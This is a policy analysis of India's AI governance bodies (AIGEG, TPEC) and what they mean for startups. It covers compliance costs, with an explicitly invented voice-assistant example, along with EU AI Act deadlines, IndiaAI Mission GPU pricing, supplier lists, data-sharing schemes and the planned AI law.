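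IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, presents AIGEG as a way to align policy across sectors "while allowing individual regulators to retain their domain-specific roles". This is consistent with the Guidelines, which proposed giving sector regulators seats on AIGEG and also left enforcement to them. The official position answers the concern that AIGEG would take over the RBI's work, but it doesn't address the critics' question of who would take part in the group's policymaking.

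There are reasonable arguments for leaving regulators out. The Guidelines asked for a small group, but their suggested list named 14 institutions and ended its examples of regulators with "etc." Regulators are also supposed to be independent of ministers. If the RBI's representative agreed to a policy in a group under the IT minister, the RBI might find it awkward to reject that policy later. The Data Protection Board, which was on the suggested list, could not have taken part because it still had no members in mid-November.

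These arguments against full membership don't explain why the order includes no other arrangement, such as a standing invitation when the group discusses finance or a duty to consult a regulator before recommending changes in that regulator's sector. AIGEG could adopt either without a new law.

Even the Guidelines' list would have left gaps for some startups, because it omitted IRDAI, which supervises insurers, and CDSCO, which licenses diagnostic software. A health startup would have had to rely on the Indian Council of Medical Research, which mainly funds and guides research, to raise its licensing problems.

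### The record since April

Neither AIGEG nor TPEC appears to have published anything by early December 2026, including any guideline, roadmap, labour assessment or list of AI uses. There is no public record of either body meeting. Tech Observer noted in April that TPEC had not announced its first meetings or its priorities, and TPEC does not seem to have announced them since.

The members may have met in private. Neither order requires minutes or reports, and Indian ministries often consult each other for months without publicity. The lack of a record is weak evidence that the members have done nothing, but it means startups have had no AIGEG guideline to follow or draft to comment on.

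The government's July answer to Parliament on AI services concerned safe harbour. The press does not seem to have reported any answer about AIGEG's own meetings or results, but newspapers cover few of the thousands of written answers Parliament receives each year.

The visible work on AI policy has come from MeitY and the regulators. When Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation in October, he said he would "request the department" to produce it, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The paper would have been a natural first assignment for AIGEG, which he chairs and whose tasks include studying gaps in regulation. When the paper was late, MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, as Hindustan Times reported on 6 December.

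AIGEG may still have helped with the paper privately. The paper itself would be the best evidence, if MeitY credits the group in it or adopts positions that other ministries have clearly agreed to. Until then, a founder who wants to influence AIGEG has no agenda or call for comments to respond to, and would probably do best to approach MeitY directly or through Nasscom.

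## Whether coordination would reduce compliance work

Founders have had little chance to influence AIGEG, but they could still benefit if it persuaded ministries and regulators to ask for the same things in the same words. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* makes this official case for the group, promising "faster coordination, clearer decision-making and a more unified approach". For most startups, compliance work would probably fall only modestly, because guidance can clear up confusion and cut duplicate paperwork but can't remove a duty that a law imposes.

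### The arguments for and against

Unclear rules are expensive for small companies. A startup that does not know whether a rule applies to it has to pay for legal advice, comply just in case or risk breaking the rule. A legal opinion costs a ten-person company about as much as it costs a bank. A single official contact point could answer such questions for free, and shared definitions of terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "AI incident" would let a startup give every customer the same answer.

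Common guidance might also limit what customers demand. A bank that is unsure what its regulator expects has good reason to write every demand it can think of into its contracts. If the RBI and MeitY jointly described adequate testing, a startup could cite that description when a bank's lawyers asked for more.

Startups might also face fewer sudden policy changes. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), which drew on 17 interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, found that the government had swung between a hands-off approach and intervention, and attributed this to disagreement among officials. MeitY favoured a light touch, while another official involved in AI policy said the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks. AIGEG gives officials a place to discuss such disagreements before they publish anything.

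The main objection is that AIGEG can't change the Acts of Parliament or regulators' directions that create most compliance work. Even the Economic Survey 2025-26 recommended keeping oversight with the existing sector regulators.

Many overlapping rules are already compatible. A startup that keeps its security logs for as long as the DPDP rules require also meets CERT-In's shorter minimum. Common guidance would make this easier to see, but the startup would still have to keep the logs.

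Coordination could increase compliance work. The Survey recommended that India "build coordination first, capacity next, and binding policy leverage last", which makes coordination a step towards binding rules. The legal framework that officials expect AIGEG to support would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, according to Aryan.

A common standard might also adopt the strictest regulator's requirements. The RBI has good reasons to want a person to be able to override a credit model, but the same control would be pointless in an app that suggests recipes. The Survey proposed lighter data rules for startups, but MeitY's order does not direct AIGEG to protect startups.

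### The March 2024 advisory

India has already issued a badly coordinated instruction on AI. In *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), an advisory issued on 1 March, MeitY told all intermediaries and platforms to get "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users.

They also had to label the output as possibly unreliable and attach permanent identifiers to any generated text, audio or video that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake. The advisory required immediate compliance and a report within 15 days.

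The IT ministry's approval requirement for new AI models did not explain how to apply for permission or how reliable a model had to be. Every language model makes mistakes, so no startup could safely assume that its own was exempt. *India's Nimble AI Approach*, from the Singapore research institute ISAS, calls the immediate response "scathing" and singles out the warnings from startups. Inc42's *IT Ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout* quotes one founder's reaction, "Bad move by India".

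Three days later, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said that only large platforms needed permission and startups did not, according to Lokmat Times' *Advisory on need for permission for AI deployment not applicable to startups* (2024). The signed advisory made no such distinction, so a cautious startup had to decide whether to rely on his statement. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that the clarification, posted on X, raised further questions about who had to comply.

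MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, a day before the reports were due. It dropped the demands for permission and reports but kept the demand for labels on unreliable models. Slashdot's *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches* quotes a TechCrunch report that the change followed criticism from Indian and foreign entrepreneurs and investors.

According to Inc42, the replacement went to eight large platforms but not to the Indian model developers Sarvam and Krutrim. IAPP still read its wording as covering almost everyone in Indian AI. IAPP also thought the new version expanded the threat of prosecution, although the first version had already warned of prosecution under the IT Act and criminal law.

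MeitY had therefore introduced and dropped a permission requirement in two weeks without any change in the law. The replacement advisory, which kept the rest of the advice, was still in force when Mohanty and Sahu published their paper in November 2024. In February 2026, MeitY turned the advice on labelling into binding rules.

AIGEG might have stopped the original advisory. An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory came from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. If so, a group in which agencies had to defend their proposals could have exposed the problems earlier. But the agency, which the paper does not name, may not have a seat on AIGEG, and MeitY issued the advisory under its own name. Coordination could also have made the requirement harder to reverse, since MeitY might have needed several other ministries to agree before withdrawing it.

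### An example: a voice assistant for lenders

Suppose a ten-person company sells a voice assistant that answers borrowers' calls about balances, due dates and paperwork. Its customers are a state-owned bank and two non-bank lenders, each paying ₹12 million a year (about $140,000). The company adapts an open model, trains it on some of the calls, runs the service on its own servers and uses a realistic stock voice.

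The table estimates the company's compliance work for a full year after the main DPDP duties start in May 2027. It assumes that ministries and regulators agree on common definitions, forms and guidance, but that no law changes. The company and all the hours are invented for illustration.

| Source of the duty | What the company does | Hours a year without common guidance | Hours with it | Result |
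|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDP Act and rules | Gets consent for training, secures calls, handles deletion and breaches | 350 | 350 | Stays |
| CERT-In directions | Keeps logs and prepares to report incidents within six hours | 100 | 80 | Shrinks |
| RBI outsourcing directions, through contracts | Answers security questionnaires and audits from three lenders | 400 | 220 | Shrinks |
| RBI model-risk guidance, through lenders | Supplies documents and test results for three validations | 200 | 150 | Shrinks |
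| IT Act and IT Rules, legal status | Works out whether it is an intermediary and whether a stock voice needs a label | 60 | 0 | Disappears |
| IT Rules, labelling | Plays a disclosure and marks recordings as AI-made | 40 | 40 | Stays, unless the guidance exempts stock voices |
| Contract law | Negotiates liability and service terms with lenders | 150 | 150 | Stays |
| India AI Governance Guidelines (voluntary) | Runs a complaints channel and writes a transparency report | 100 | 60 | Shrinks |
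| Total | | 1,400 | 1,050 | |

Common guidance would save this company 350 hours a year, a quarter of its compliance work. If an hour of staff time costs ₹750, that is worth about ₹260,000 (roughly $3,000). The saving is useful but unlikely to be the difference between survival and failure, and compliance would still take about half of one employee's working year.

Nearly two-thirds of the saving, 230 hours, comes from the two sets of RBI requirements. MeitY could arrange most of the rest, since it oversees CERT-In and writes the IT Rules, but it can't make the RBI accept a standard questionnaire or a common set of test documents. Lenders might keep their own questionnaires even if the RBI accepted a standard one, because they remain responsible if the assistant leaks a customer's data.

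The company would save much more if it had ten lenders instead of three, because it would avoid answering the same questions ten times. But it would save only 250 hours if it now ignores the voluntary Guidelines and common guidance made them compulsory.

The table also leaves out the one-off work of preparing for May 2027. The International Bar Association's *The practicalities of implementing India’s Digital Personal Data Protection Act* lists checking for gaps, redesigning log systems and rebuilding consent notices among the expected tasks. AIGEG would have to issue its guidance soon to save companies much of that work.

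### The evidence on costs

No public survey appears to measure what compliance costs Indian AI startups. The best-known recent figures come from the consultancy EY, which surveyed about 150 professionals across several sectors on the DPDP Act. Nearly 71% of the enterprises surveyed struggled to interpret the Act and its rules, and 80% had not updated their privacy policies, according to BestMediaInfo's *Nearly 71% Indian enterprises struggle to interpret DPDP Act*.

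EY ran the survey and sells compliance services, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared. The survey measures readiness rather than hours or money spent on compliance, and its sample of 150 covers several sectors, so it can't show much about AI startups. Still, the 71% figure gives some support for coordination, since clearer guidance should help companies that can't interpret the law. The need may be smaller among lenders and their suppliers, because EY's *India's data privacy shift* found stronger compliance in finance and technology.

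In June 2026, NDTV reported an industry estimate that startups might face 10–20% higher costs. The figure did not come from a survey. The same article reports that industry leaders expect demand to surge for consent platforms, privacy tools and AI audit systems, so some of the people describing the burden may also expect to profit from it.

Lawyers have given reasons to expect a heavier burden on small companies, but they haven't measured it. The law firm ELP's *Same rules different realities MSMEs under the DPDP Act* (2025) argues that treating small businesses the same as larger ones raises their compliance costs and legal risks. The company in the example would count as a micro enterprise, the smallest official category, because its turnover is below ₹100 million. SFLC.in's *Smaller Firms Will Need Substantial Restructuring* reports the lawyer Mishi Choudhary's view that young companies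 can't realistically meet breach-reporting deadlines without buying outside tools.

A better method is to ask what share of senior managers' time goes on government regulations in a typical week, as the World Bank (2025) did in a 2021–22 survey of 9,376 businesses of all kinds in India. The question would suit startups well, because a founder's time is often their scarcest resource, but the survey predates the DPDP Act and was not about AI. A newer World Bank survey, from 2025, also chose businesses at random, and the bank paid for it itself. A similar survey of a few hundred AI startups, repeated after May 2027, would show whether coordination was saving them any time.

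The government could also have estimated the costs before it made the rules. CUTS International's *Industry stakeholders flag compliance costs and obligations in DPDP Rules before finalisation* reports that the consumer group asked for a regulatory impact assessment of the draft. The assessment would have compared the costs and benefits of each requirement with those of the alternatives. The government does not appear to have published one.

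### "Deploy", "pilot" and "defer"

AIGEG's task of sorting uses of AI could affect some startups' sales much more than their paperwork. Under the heading "Sequencing over Speed", the Economic Survey 2025-26 proposed three categories: uses to adopt quickly because India is ready, uses to test in trials because it is less sure, and uses to delay because workers or institutions need more time. The Survey described a risk that companies would automate routine service work faster than the economy could create other jobs. It also recognised that delaying AI to protect jobs could leave companies stuck at low productivity.

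MeitY's order lists four factors to consider: data availability, skills, legal frameworks and "capacity for labour adjustment", or how easily affected workers could move to other jobs. These concern how ready India is for a use of AI. A legal risk category, such as "high-risk" in European law, instead depends on how badly a system could harm people, and it carries legal duties.

A product could do well on one scale and badly on the other. Software that reads chest X-rays can cause serious harm, but AIGEG might still choose "deploy" because many districts have too few radiologists. A voice assistant that reads out loan balances is much less dangerous, but AIGEG might choose "defer" because the assistant could replace thousands of call-centre workers.

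AIGEG does not appear to have published criteria beyond the four factors. It has not explained how it would weigh good data against likely job losses, or whether it would classify individual products, tasks or whole industries. A startup also cannot know how long "defer" would last or whether it could appeal.

A company could legally keep selling a product in the "defer" category, but its customers might stop buying it. A state-owned bank would find it awkward to ignore a group of ministers and senior officials, and a private lender's board might postpone a purchase until the label changed. Investors would probably ask about the label too.

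If AIGEG put automated loan calls in the "defer" category and the state-owned bank in the example did not renew its contract, the company would lose ₹12 million a year. That is a third of its revenue and more than 40 times what common guidance would save it. A "pilot" label could also be a problem if lenders took it to mean small trials with no commitment to buy. A "deploy" label would help by reassuring cautious buyers. Startups that lobby AIGEG would do well to begin with the criteria for these labels.

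### Selling in Europe

Indian authorities can't change foreign law, however well they coordinate. For startups with European customers, the most important foreign law is the EU's AI Act. It applies to companies anywhere that place AI systems on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Selling the voice assistant to a single German lender would make the Act apply, and the EU's privacy law would also cover the callers' data.

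The EU changed the Act's timetable through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the law delayed duties for many high-risk systems but added bans and expanded the enforcement role of the European Commission's AI Office.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure when people are dealing with AI; machine-readable marking of generated content by new systems |
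| 2 December 2026 | The same marking for systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026; two new bans, including one on AI designed to make intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

For many Indian startups, the EU's disclosure duty will be more pressing than its high-risk rules, because the duty covers any AI system that interacts directly with people. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the EU did not postpone this duty.

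If the company in the example signed its first German lender in 2027, the disclosure and marking duties would both apply from the first day. The assistant would have to tell callers they were talking to AI, unless this was obvious, and mark its synthetic speech so that software could detect it. The company could probably reuse some of its work on India's labelling rules, but would have to check that its markers met the European requirements.

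The assistant should not count as high-risk while it only answers questions about existing loans. Credit scoring does count, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. If the assistant began judging whether callers were creditworthy, the company would need documented risk management, human oversight, a formal assessment before sale and a representative in the EU from 2 December 2027. A feature that inferred callers' emotions from their voices could also make the assistant high-risk.

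Much of the evidence for a European assessment would resemble what Indian lenders need to validate a model. AIGEG could help exporters by encouraging Indian regulators to accept documents in the European format, so startups could prepare them once. European authorities would still decide whether the product complied.

The maximum fine for breaking the disclosure or high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for small companies the lower figure applies. The company in the example has turnover of ₹36 million, so its maximum fine would be about ₹1.1 million (roughly $13,000), about what a year of its Indian compliance work costs.

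## Computing power, public funding and government contracts

The voice-assistant company in the last example would spend about ₹1.1 million a year on compliance, while training a model on 64 rented processors for a month could cost it five times as much. For a startup that trains models, cheaper computing power could therefore be worth more than any reduction in paperwork. But AIGEG has no processors or budget of its own, whereas the IndiaAI Mission, run by a division of MeitY called IndiaAI, has both.

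### How the Mission supplies GPUs

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that do many calculations at once, which suits them to training and running AI models. Private companies such as Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, rather than the Mission, buy most of the GPUs, install them in data centres and rent them by the hour to users IndiaAI has approved. These companies had committed more than 38,000 GPUs by October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). The government has invited bids for another 10,000, including 3,000 for its own use, and expects the total to pass 50,000.

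IndiaAI sets the price of GPU time by competitive bidding. Companies first have to pass a technical review. In the first round, 19 applied and ten qualified, according to NeGD (2025), the government's digital services division. Companies that qualify then quote an hourly price for each type of GPU. The lowest bid, known as L1, becomes the price for that type, and other companies can join if they match or beat it.

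The average L1 price is nearly ₹115 (about $1.30) per GPU per hour, but prices vary widely by chip. MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists on-demand rates from ₹45 for an Nvidia L4, a modest chip for running models, to ₹323 for a B200, one of Nvidia's most powerful. Longer rentals are cheaper, with one AMD chip falling from ₹169 an hour on demand to half that with a twelve-month commitment. A startup with a year's cash left can't easily make that commitment.

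#### Who can apply

Startups, small businesses, researchers, students and government bodies can all apply through an online portal. For startups, the criteria in IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?* appear to include official recognition as a startup, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding (about $58,000 or $116,000). Official recognition is limited to companies up to ten years old with turnover of no more than ₹1 billion, so most startups should qualify for it. The revenue or funding requirement is harder to meet. Two founders with a prototype, no investors and few sales would fail it, although they probably need cheap computing power most.

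IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours. That is enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days, which would cover many small fine-tuning jobs. Larger requests go to a committee that accepts proposals from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month. A startup that misses the March deadline would have to apply in April and wait until 10 May for an answer. If approved, it has 30 days to start using the GPUs before the approval expires.

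#### The price of a training run

Suppose a startup wants 64 GPUs for 30 days to adapt an open model to several Indian languages. It needs 64 × 30 × 24 = 46,080 GPU-hours, so it has to go to the committee. At ₹115 an hour, the bill would be about ₹5.3 million (₹53 lakh, or $62,000).

That price is before the subsidy. In a written answer to Parliament, Rajya Sabha's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), MeitY gave ₹115 as the average bid and said the government would "additionally" cover up to 40% of an eligible user's costs. The startup would pay the rest to the company that owns the GPUs. A 40% subsidy would reduce ₹115 to ₹69, which explains the price of about ₹65 an hour that Singh, in *India's AI compute race*, and other journalists give.

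| Basis for the price | ₹ per GPU-hour | Cost of 46,080 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average lowest bid | 115 | ₹5.3 million |
| The same with a 40% subsidy | 69 | ₹3.2 million |
| Nvidia H100 rented by the month, 2025 rate | 134 | ₹6.2 million |
| The same with a 40% subsidy | 80 | ₹3.7 million |
| World market price quoted by the IT minister, early 2025 | 259 | ₹11.9 million |

In Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*, Vaishnaw puts the world price at $2.50 to $3 an hour. The table uses the top of that range. The H100 is a better comparison than the average, which includes much weaker chips. Even without a subsidy, it costs about half the world price.

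The government does not appear to have updated its comparison for 2026. An official said in October that the Mission's prices were still "much lower compared to GPU prices anywhere else" but gave no figure, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The startup should get a current quote from a commercial cloud company before estimating how much the Mission would save it. It should also budget for storage and a failed first attempt.

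Companies that build foundation models get different terms. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that the government would cover all their training costs, far above the 25% limit reported for the first four companies. The government is set to take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam, one of those four, in return for computing support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At Sarvam's reported valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

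### Unused GPUs and startups that can't get them

By August 2026, the Mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours of subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If all 38,000 GPUs were running, they could supply that in about ten days.

The official figure for hours is probably too low. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the subsidies allocated by about May at ₹13.26 billion, which would be more than ₹1,400 for each approved hour, or 12 times the average price. MeitY may have counted hours on servers with eight GPUs each, but even eight times as many hours would occupy the full pool for less than three months. A senior official also told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake" in India.

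Two weeks later, founders told the same newspaper that they could not get enough GPUs. Deliveries were taking three or four months, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). The managing partner of SenseAI Ventures said young startups could usually afford computing in their first year because cloud companies gave them free credits, but that access was the bigger problem.

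Both accounts could be true. Some of the founders were buying chips rather than renting them. CynLr, a robotics company, has to wait for the GPU cards it orders, and a subsidised GPU in a distant data centre may not be a substitute. The Mission's pool may also lack the chips some startups need. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that many of the GPUs were better suited to running models than to training large ones. Some of the GPUs that companies have committed to the Mission may also not be installed yet.

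The rental terms may also deter startups. Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases was risky for fine-tuning. A 30-day training run would need five leases, and engineers would have to save their progress and restart the run with each new lease. The limit can't apply to everyone, because MeitY's price list includes rentals of up to a year, but a startup should check whether it applies to them before planning a long run.

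Cheap GPUs are less useful to the many startups that build on another company's model. A startup that sends its users' requests to OpenAI or Anthropic pays for the amount of text those companies' models process, and the Mission's subsidy doesn't lower that bill. The startup would benefit only if it switched to an open model and ran it on rented GPUs. Some seem to be considering this, since Kate says more than 60% of the startups asking for access want to run models for their users rather than train them.

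### The five-year guarantee

On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw said that the government would guarantee the use of new GPUs for up to five years, in phases. MeitY changed the bidding terms accordingly. An official told Business Standard that the government would buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to startups, researchers and others as they applied.

A company that buys GPUs for the Mission loses money if nobody rents them. Under the new terms, the government would bear that risk, which should attract more bidders and make it easier for them to raise money. MeitY is also likely to encourage these companies to sell computing power abroad at commercial prices until Indian demand grows.

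The guarantee could be expensive. If the 7,000 GPUs open to bidding ran around the clock for five years, they would provide about 307 million GPU-hours. At ₹115 per GPU-hour, that would cost ₹35 billion (about $410 million), or ₹7 billion a year. The newest chips would cost more, but the government could buy fewer hours, and users would pay part of the cost.

On paper, the Mission can afford this. It has ₹103.72 billion for five years but spent only ₹192 million in 2024–25, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis of the national budget by the Takshashila Institution, a think tank. The government then cut the 2025–26 budget from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion and set aside ₹10 billion for 2026–27. Even if the Mission spent both years' budgets in full, it would have used less than a fifth of its total in three years. But the guarantee would run until late 2031 or later, more than two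 years after the Mission's five years end, so a future government would have to fund the last part.

The physicist Nishant Sahdev objects to this kind of spending altogether. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), he argues that computing gets cheaper without public help and that GPUs are outdated within a few years. His argument is stronger against a five-year purchase than against renting by the month, because the government could still be paying 2026 prices for 2026 chips in 2031. It is weaker for a startup that needs GPUs now, when they are scarce, because the startup may lose more money by waiting for prices to fall than it would spend on the chips.

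A guarantee to GPU owners also doesn't give startups certainty. Kate says many startups promise customers fixed prices for long periods and can't absorb a sudden rise in computing costs. MeitY could pass some of its five-year certainty on to startups, for example by letting them reserve GPUs for a year at a fixed price without paying in advance.

### A list of approved suppliers

In the speech in which he promised the consultation paper on AI regulation, Vaishnaw also said that the government would approve a certain number of startups and other companies to supply AI to government departments. Only those companies would be able to bid for central and state government AI projects. He said the aim was to ensure that departments use AI safely and within set limits.

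This may be the most important of the October plans for startups. A startup that fails to get subsidised GPUs can rent them elsewhere, but one left off the list can't replace the government as a customer. The plan covers "government departments", so a state-owned bank could probably still buy from an unlisted company, but a public hospital or a state school system might not be able to.

MeitY does not appear to have published the terms for joining the list. With good terms, the list would help small companies. A startup could prove once that its product was secure and reliable, instead of persuading each department separately as it must now. An official nervous about buying from a ten-person company could point to the list if anyone questioned the decision.

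If its terms are bad, the list would leave the market to large IT companies. The Mission's first GPU tender shows this risk. It originally required the main bidder to have average turnover of ₹1 billion, and MeitY halved this after smaller companies complained, according to *Government relaxes eligibility norms for procuring 10000 GPUs to benefit small players*. Even the lower threshold was about 14 times the turnover of the voice-assistant company. A high threshold makes some sense for a company that must buy thousands of GPUs, but very little for one that sells software.

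| Entry term | A version that lets small companies in | A version that shuts them out |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | No minimum for recognised startups | A minimum of ₹500 million |
| Experience | A successful trial or demonstration | Several completed government contracts |
| Security | One certificate that every department accepts | A new audit for each department |
| Number of places | Everyone who meets the standard | A fixed number of companies |
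| New applications | Every few months | Once every three years |

The last two rows may be the most important, because a startup founded in 2027 can't apply to a list that closed in 2026. The GPU scheme is again a useful example because it began inviting new suppliers every quarter after its first round.

An unlisted startup could still work as a subcontractor. If a listed company won a ₹10 million contract and kept 30% for managing it, the startup would get ₹7 million for doing most of the work. The startup would also have no direct relationship with the department, so it would have a harder time winning the next contract.

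Vaishnaw did not say who would choose the companies. MeitY is the most likely candidate, but it doesn't control what other ministries buy, and states run their own procurement. AIGEG would be a natural place for the central ministries to agree on common entry terms, but it has no seats for the states, so MeitY would have to persuade them separately.

### Money for health, farming and education

AIGEG will probably have the most influence over which uses of AI get public money. In April 2026, senior officials told Aryan that the group would steer most funding to a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education. They wanted measurable results within 12 to 18 months.

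The group's founding order gives it no power to allocate money, so MeitY and the Mission would have to carry this out. They probably would, because Vaishnaw leads both AIGEG and MeitY and already held similar views. Aryan's *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs* reported that he said in September 2025, seven months before AIGEG existed, that the government would prefer small models for particular sectors, including these three. It is therefore hard to credit AIGEG with a change of direction.

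Recent grants fit the same pattern. On 2 December 2026, the Mission and the National Cancer Grid, a network of cancer hospitals, invited proposals for AI in cancer care, offering each team a pilot grant of up to ₹5 million (about $58,000), according to Webindia123's *IndiaAI Mission invites proposals for AI-based cancer care solutions* (2026). The maximum is more than the Mission's typical application grant and almost enough to pay for the example training run at full price.

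Startups that already have a working product in one of the three sectors would benefit most. Within a year, a company whose app gives farmers advice in Marathi could expand to more districts and count the farmers it reached. A company still designing a diagnostic tool would struggle, because it may need a clinical investigation and a licence from CDSCO before any hospital can use the tool. Education startups that sell to families would have to adapt to the DPDP Act's rules on children in May 2027, in the middle of the period.

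Startups in finance, law, manufacturing and customer service would compete for a smaller share of public money. Most of them rely on private investors, so few would close as a result. Startups working on long research projects have more to lose, since private investors are also reluctant to wait. After 18 months, a team trying to build a better speech model for a language with few recordings might only be able to measure its own progress.

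The short deadline could also distort what the winners do. They can easily count how many X-rays a model has read, but finding out whether patients got treatment sooner takes longer. If the Mission pays for the number of X-rays read, the winners will work to increase that number.

Concentrating the money is still reasonable. The government would probably learn more from a few well-funded trials in public hospitals than from hundreds of small grants, and private investors tend to neglect farmers and government schools as customers. But the government is often the buyer in these sectors. A startup could win a grant, run a successful trial in a public hospital and then be unable to sell to that hospital because it was not on the approved list. Whoever writes the list's entry terms should let successful trials count towards admission.

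### Access to data

Several critics think the Mission should spend more on data. Computing takes up more than 40% of its budget, according to a Takshashila analysis that Sahdev cites. Subbarao told Singh that even 50,000 H100s "will not save you" if there is too little text in Indian languages to train on. The Mission's data platform, AIKosh, held 367 datasets in May 2025, but it is hard to tell from that number whether any of them were large or clean enough to train a useful model.

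One of MeitY's two newer ideas is to set up "data trusts". In July 2026, Vaishnaw said the government was considering them, and that industry representatives had suggested the idea to him. Each trust would hold Indian data from one sector, with clear rules on its use, and make it available to startups, researchers and other companies, according to IANS's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). The Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad would host the first trial. With a trust, a startup that wanted chest X-rays from 20 hospitals could negotiate one agreement instead of 20. But the hospitals would first have to agree to supply the X-rays, and Vaishnaw did not explain why they would.

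The other idea has reached the stage of written guidance. On 31 October, MeitY's secretary launched a handbook on using the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). DEPA is an Indian design for sharing data under technical controls. In the version for AI training that iSPIRT helped to develop, a startup never receives a copy of the data:

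1. The hospital and the startup sign an electronic contract that sets out what the startup may train.
2. The hospital removes direct identifiers, such as names, and encrypts the records.
3. The startup sends its training program to a sealed computing environment, which decrypts the records only while the program runs.
4. The program adds a controlled amount of random noise during training, to limit what the model can reveal about any one patient.
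5. The startup receives the trained model, and the records stay behind.

This could reassure a hospital that would never email its records to a ten-person company. But noise makes a model less accurate, especially when there are few records, and engineers can't look at the data to see why a model is failing. The handbook does not require anyone to share data, and both sides would still have their duties under the DPDP Act.

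MeitY is responsible for both ideas. AIGEG could help most by persuading the ministries that hold useful data to take part. The health ministry would be among the most important of these, but it has no seat on the group.

### State incentives

States have their own money for AI, and neither AIGEG nor MeitY decides how they spend it. Maharashtra set up three committees in October 2026 to carry out its AI policy. A state-level executive panel approves incentives and subsidies for AI projects, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra Govt Sets Up 3-Tier Panels to Oversee AI Policy, Approve Incentives* (2026). Gujarat started a shared GPU service in September for government departments, institutions and selected startups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026).

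A startup that fails the Mission's revenue and funding test might have a better chance of getting support from a state government. It should check whether the state requires a local office or local staff, and whether it can combine state support with a central subsidy for the same project. A state grant may also help it win its first government customer, unless the state decides to buy only from companies on the central list.

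## The planned AI law

In autumn 2026, the central government was preparing an AI law, less than a year after calling such a law unnecessary. MeitY has not published a draft. As of 6 December, the consultation paper that should come before the draft was about four weeks late.

### From no law to a planned law

In December 2025 the government was against new AI legislation. MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said on 16 December that it would avoid an AI law unless one was "absolutely necessary", partly because India already had many laws, according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). Three days later the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a "horizontal" AI law, meaning one that covers every sector, at that stage. The government's Press Information Bureau published his answer as *India AI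 Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

The first sign of a change came in late April 2026, when unnamed officials told Aryan that AIGEG would push for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. Their remarks don't commit the government to anything, and "framework" could mean a new Act or just new rules under an existing one.

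Vaishnaw, the IT minister, went further on 11 June, telling the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new AI law because the IT Act dated from a very different world, as Nadkarni reported. On 3 July Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026). He declined to give a date, since officials can draft a law but don't decide when it comes out. On 9 July he added that MeitY would begin consulting stakeholders and drafting.

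On 8 October Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper within a month. On 23 October he said AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). EconoTimes describes this as a change in the government's position that he did not explain, but he had said much the same in June. The paper was then still a few weeks away, according to both EconoTimes and the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

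It does not appear to have come out since. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, and Hindustan Times linked it to global concerns over AI and encryption. This is plausible, because Indian regulators had been worrying about such models for months. In June the RBI gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their vulnerability to cyberattacks using frontier AI. Its deputy governor said the government was looking at "Mythos-class" models, a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws. But the government's second copyright paper is also months late, so the delay may be due as much to ordinary slowness as to these concerns.

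If the explanation is right, the paper may cover the most capable models in more detail than Vaishnaw suggested in October. Few Indian startups build such models, but many pay to use them.

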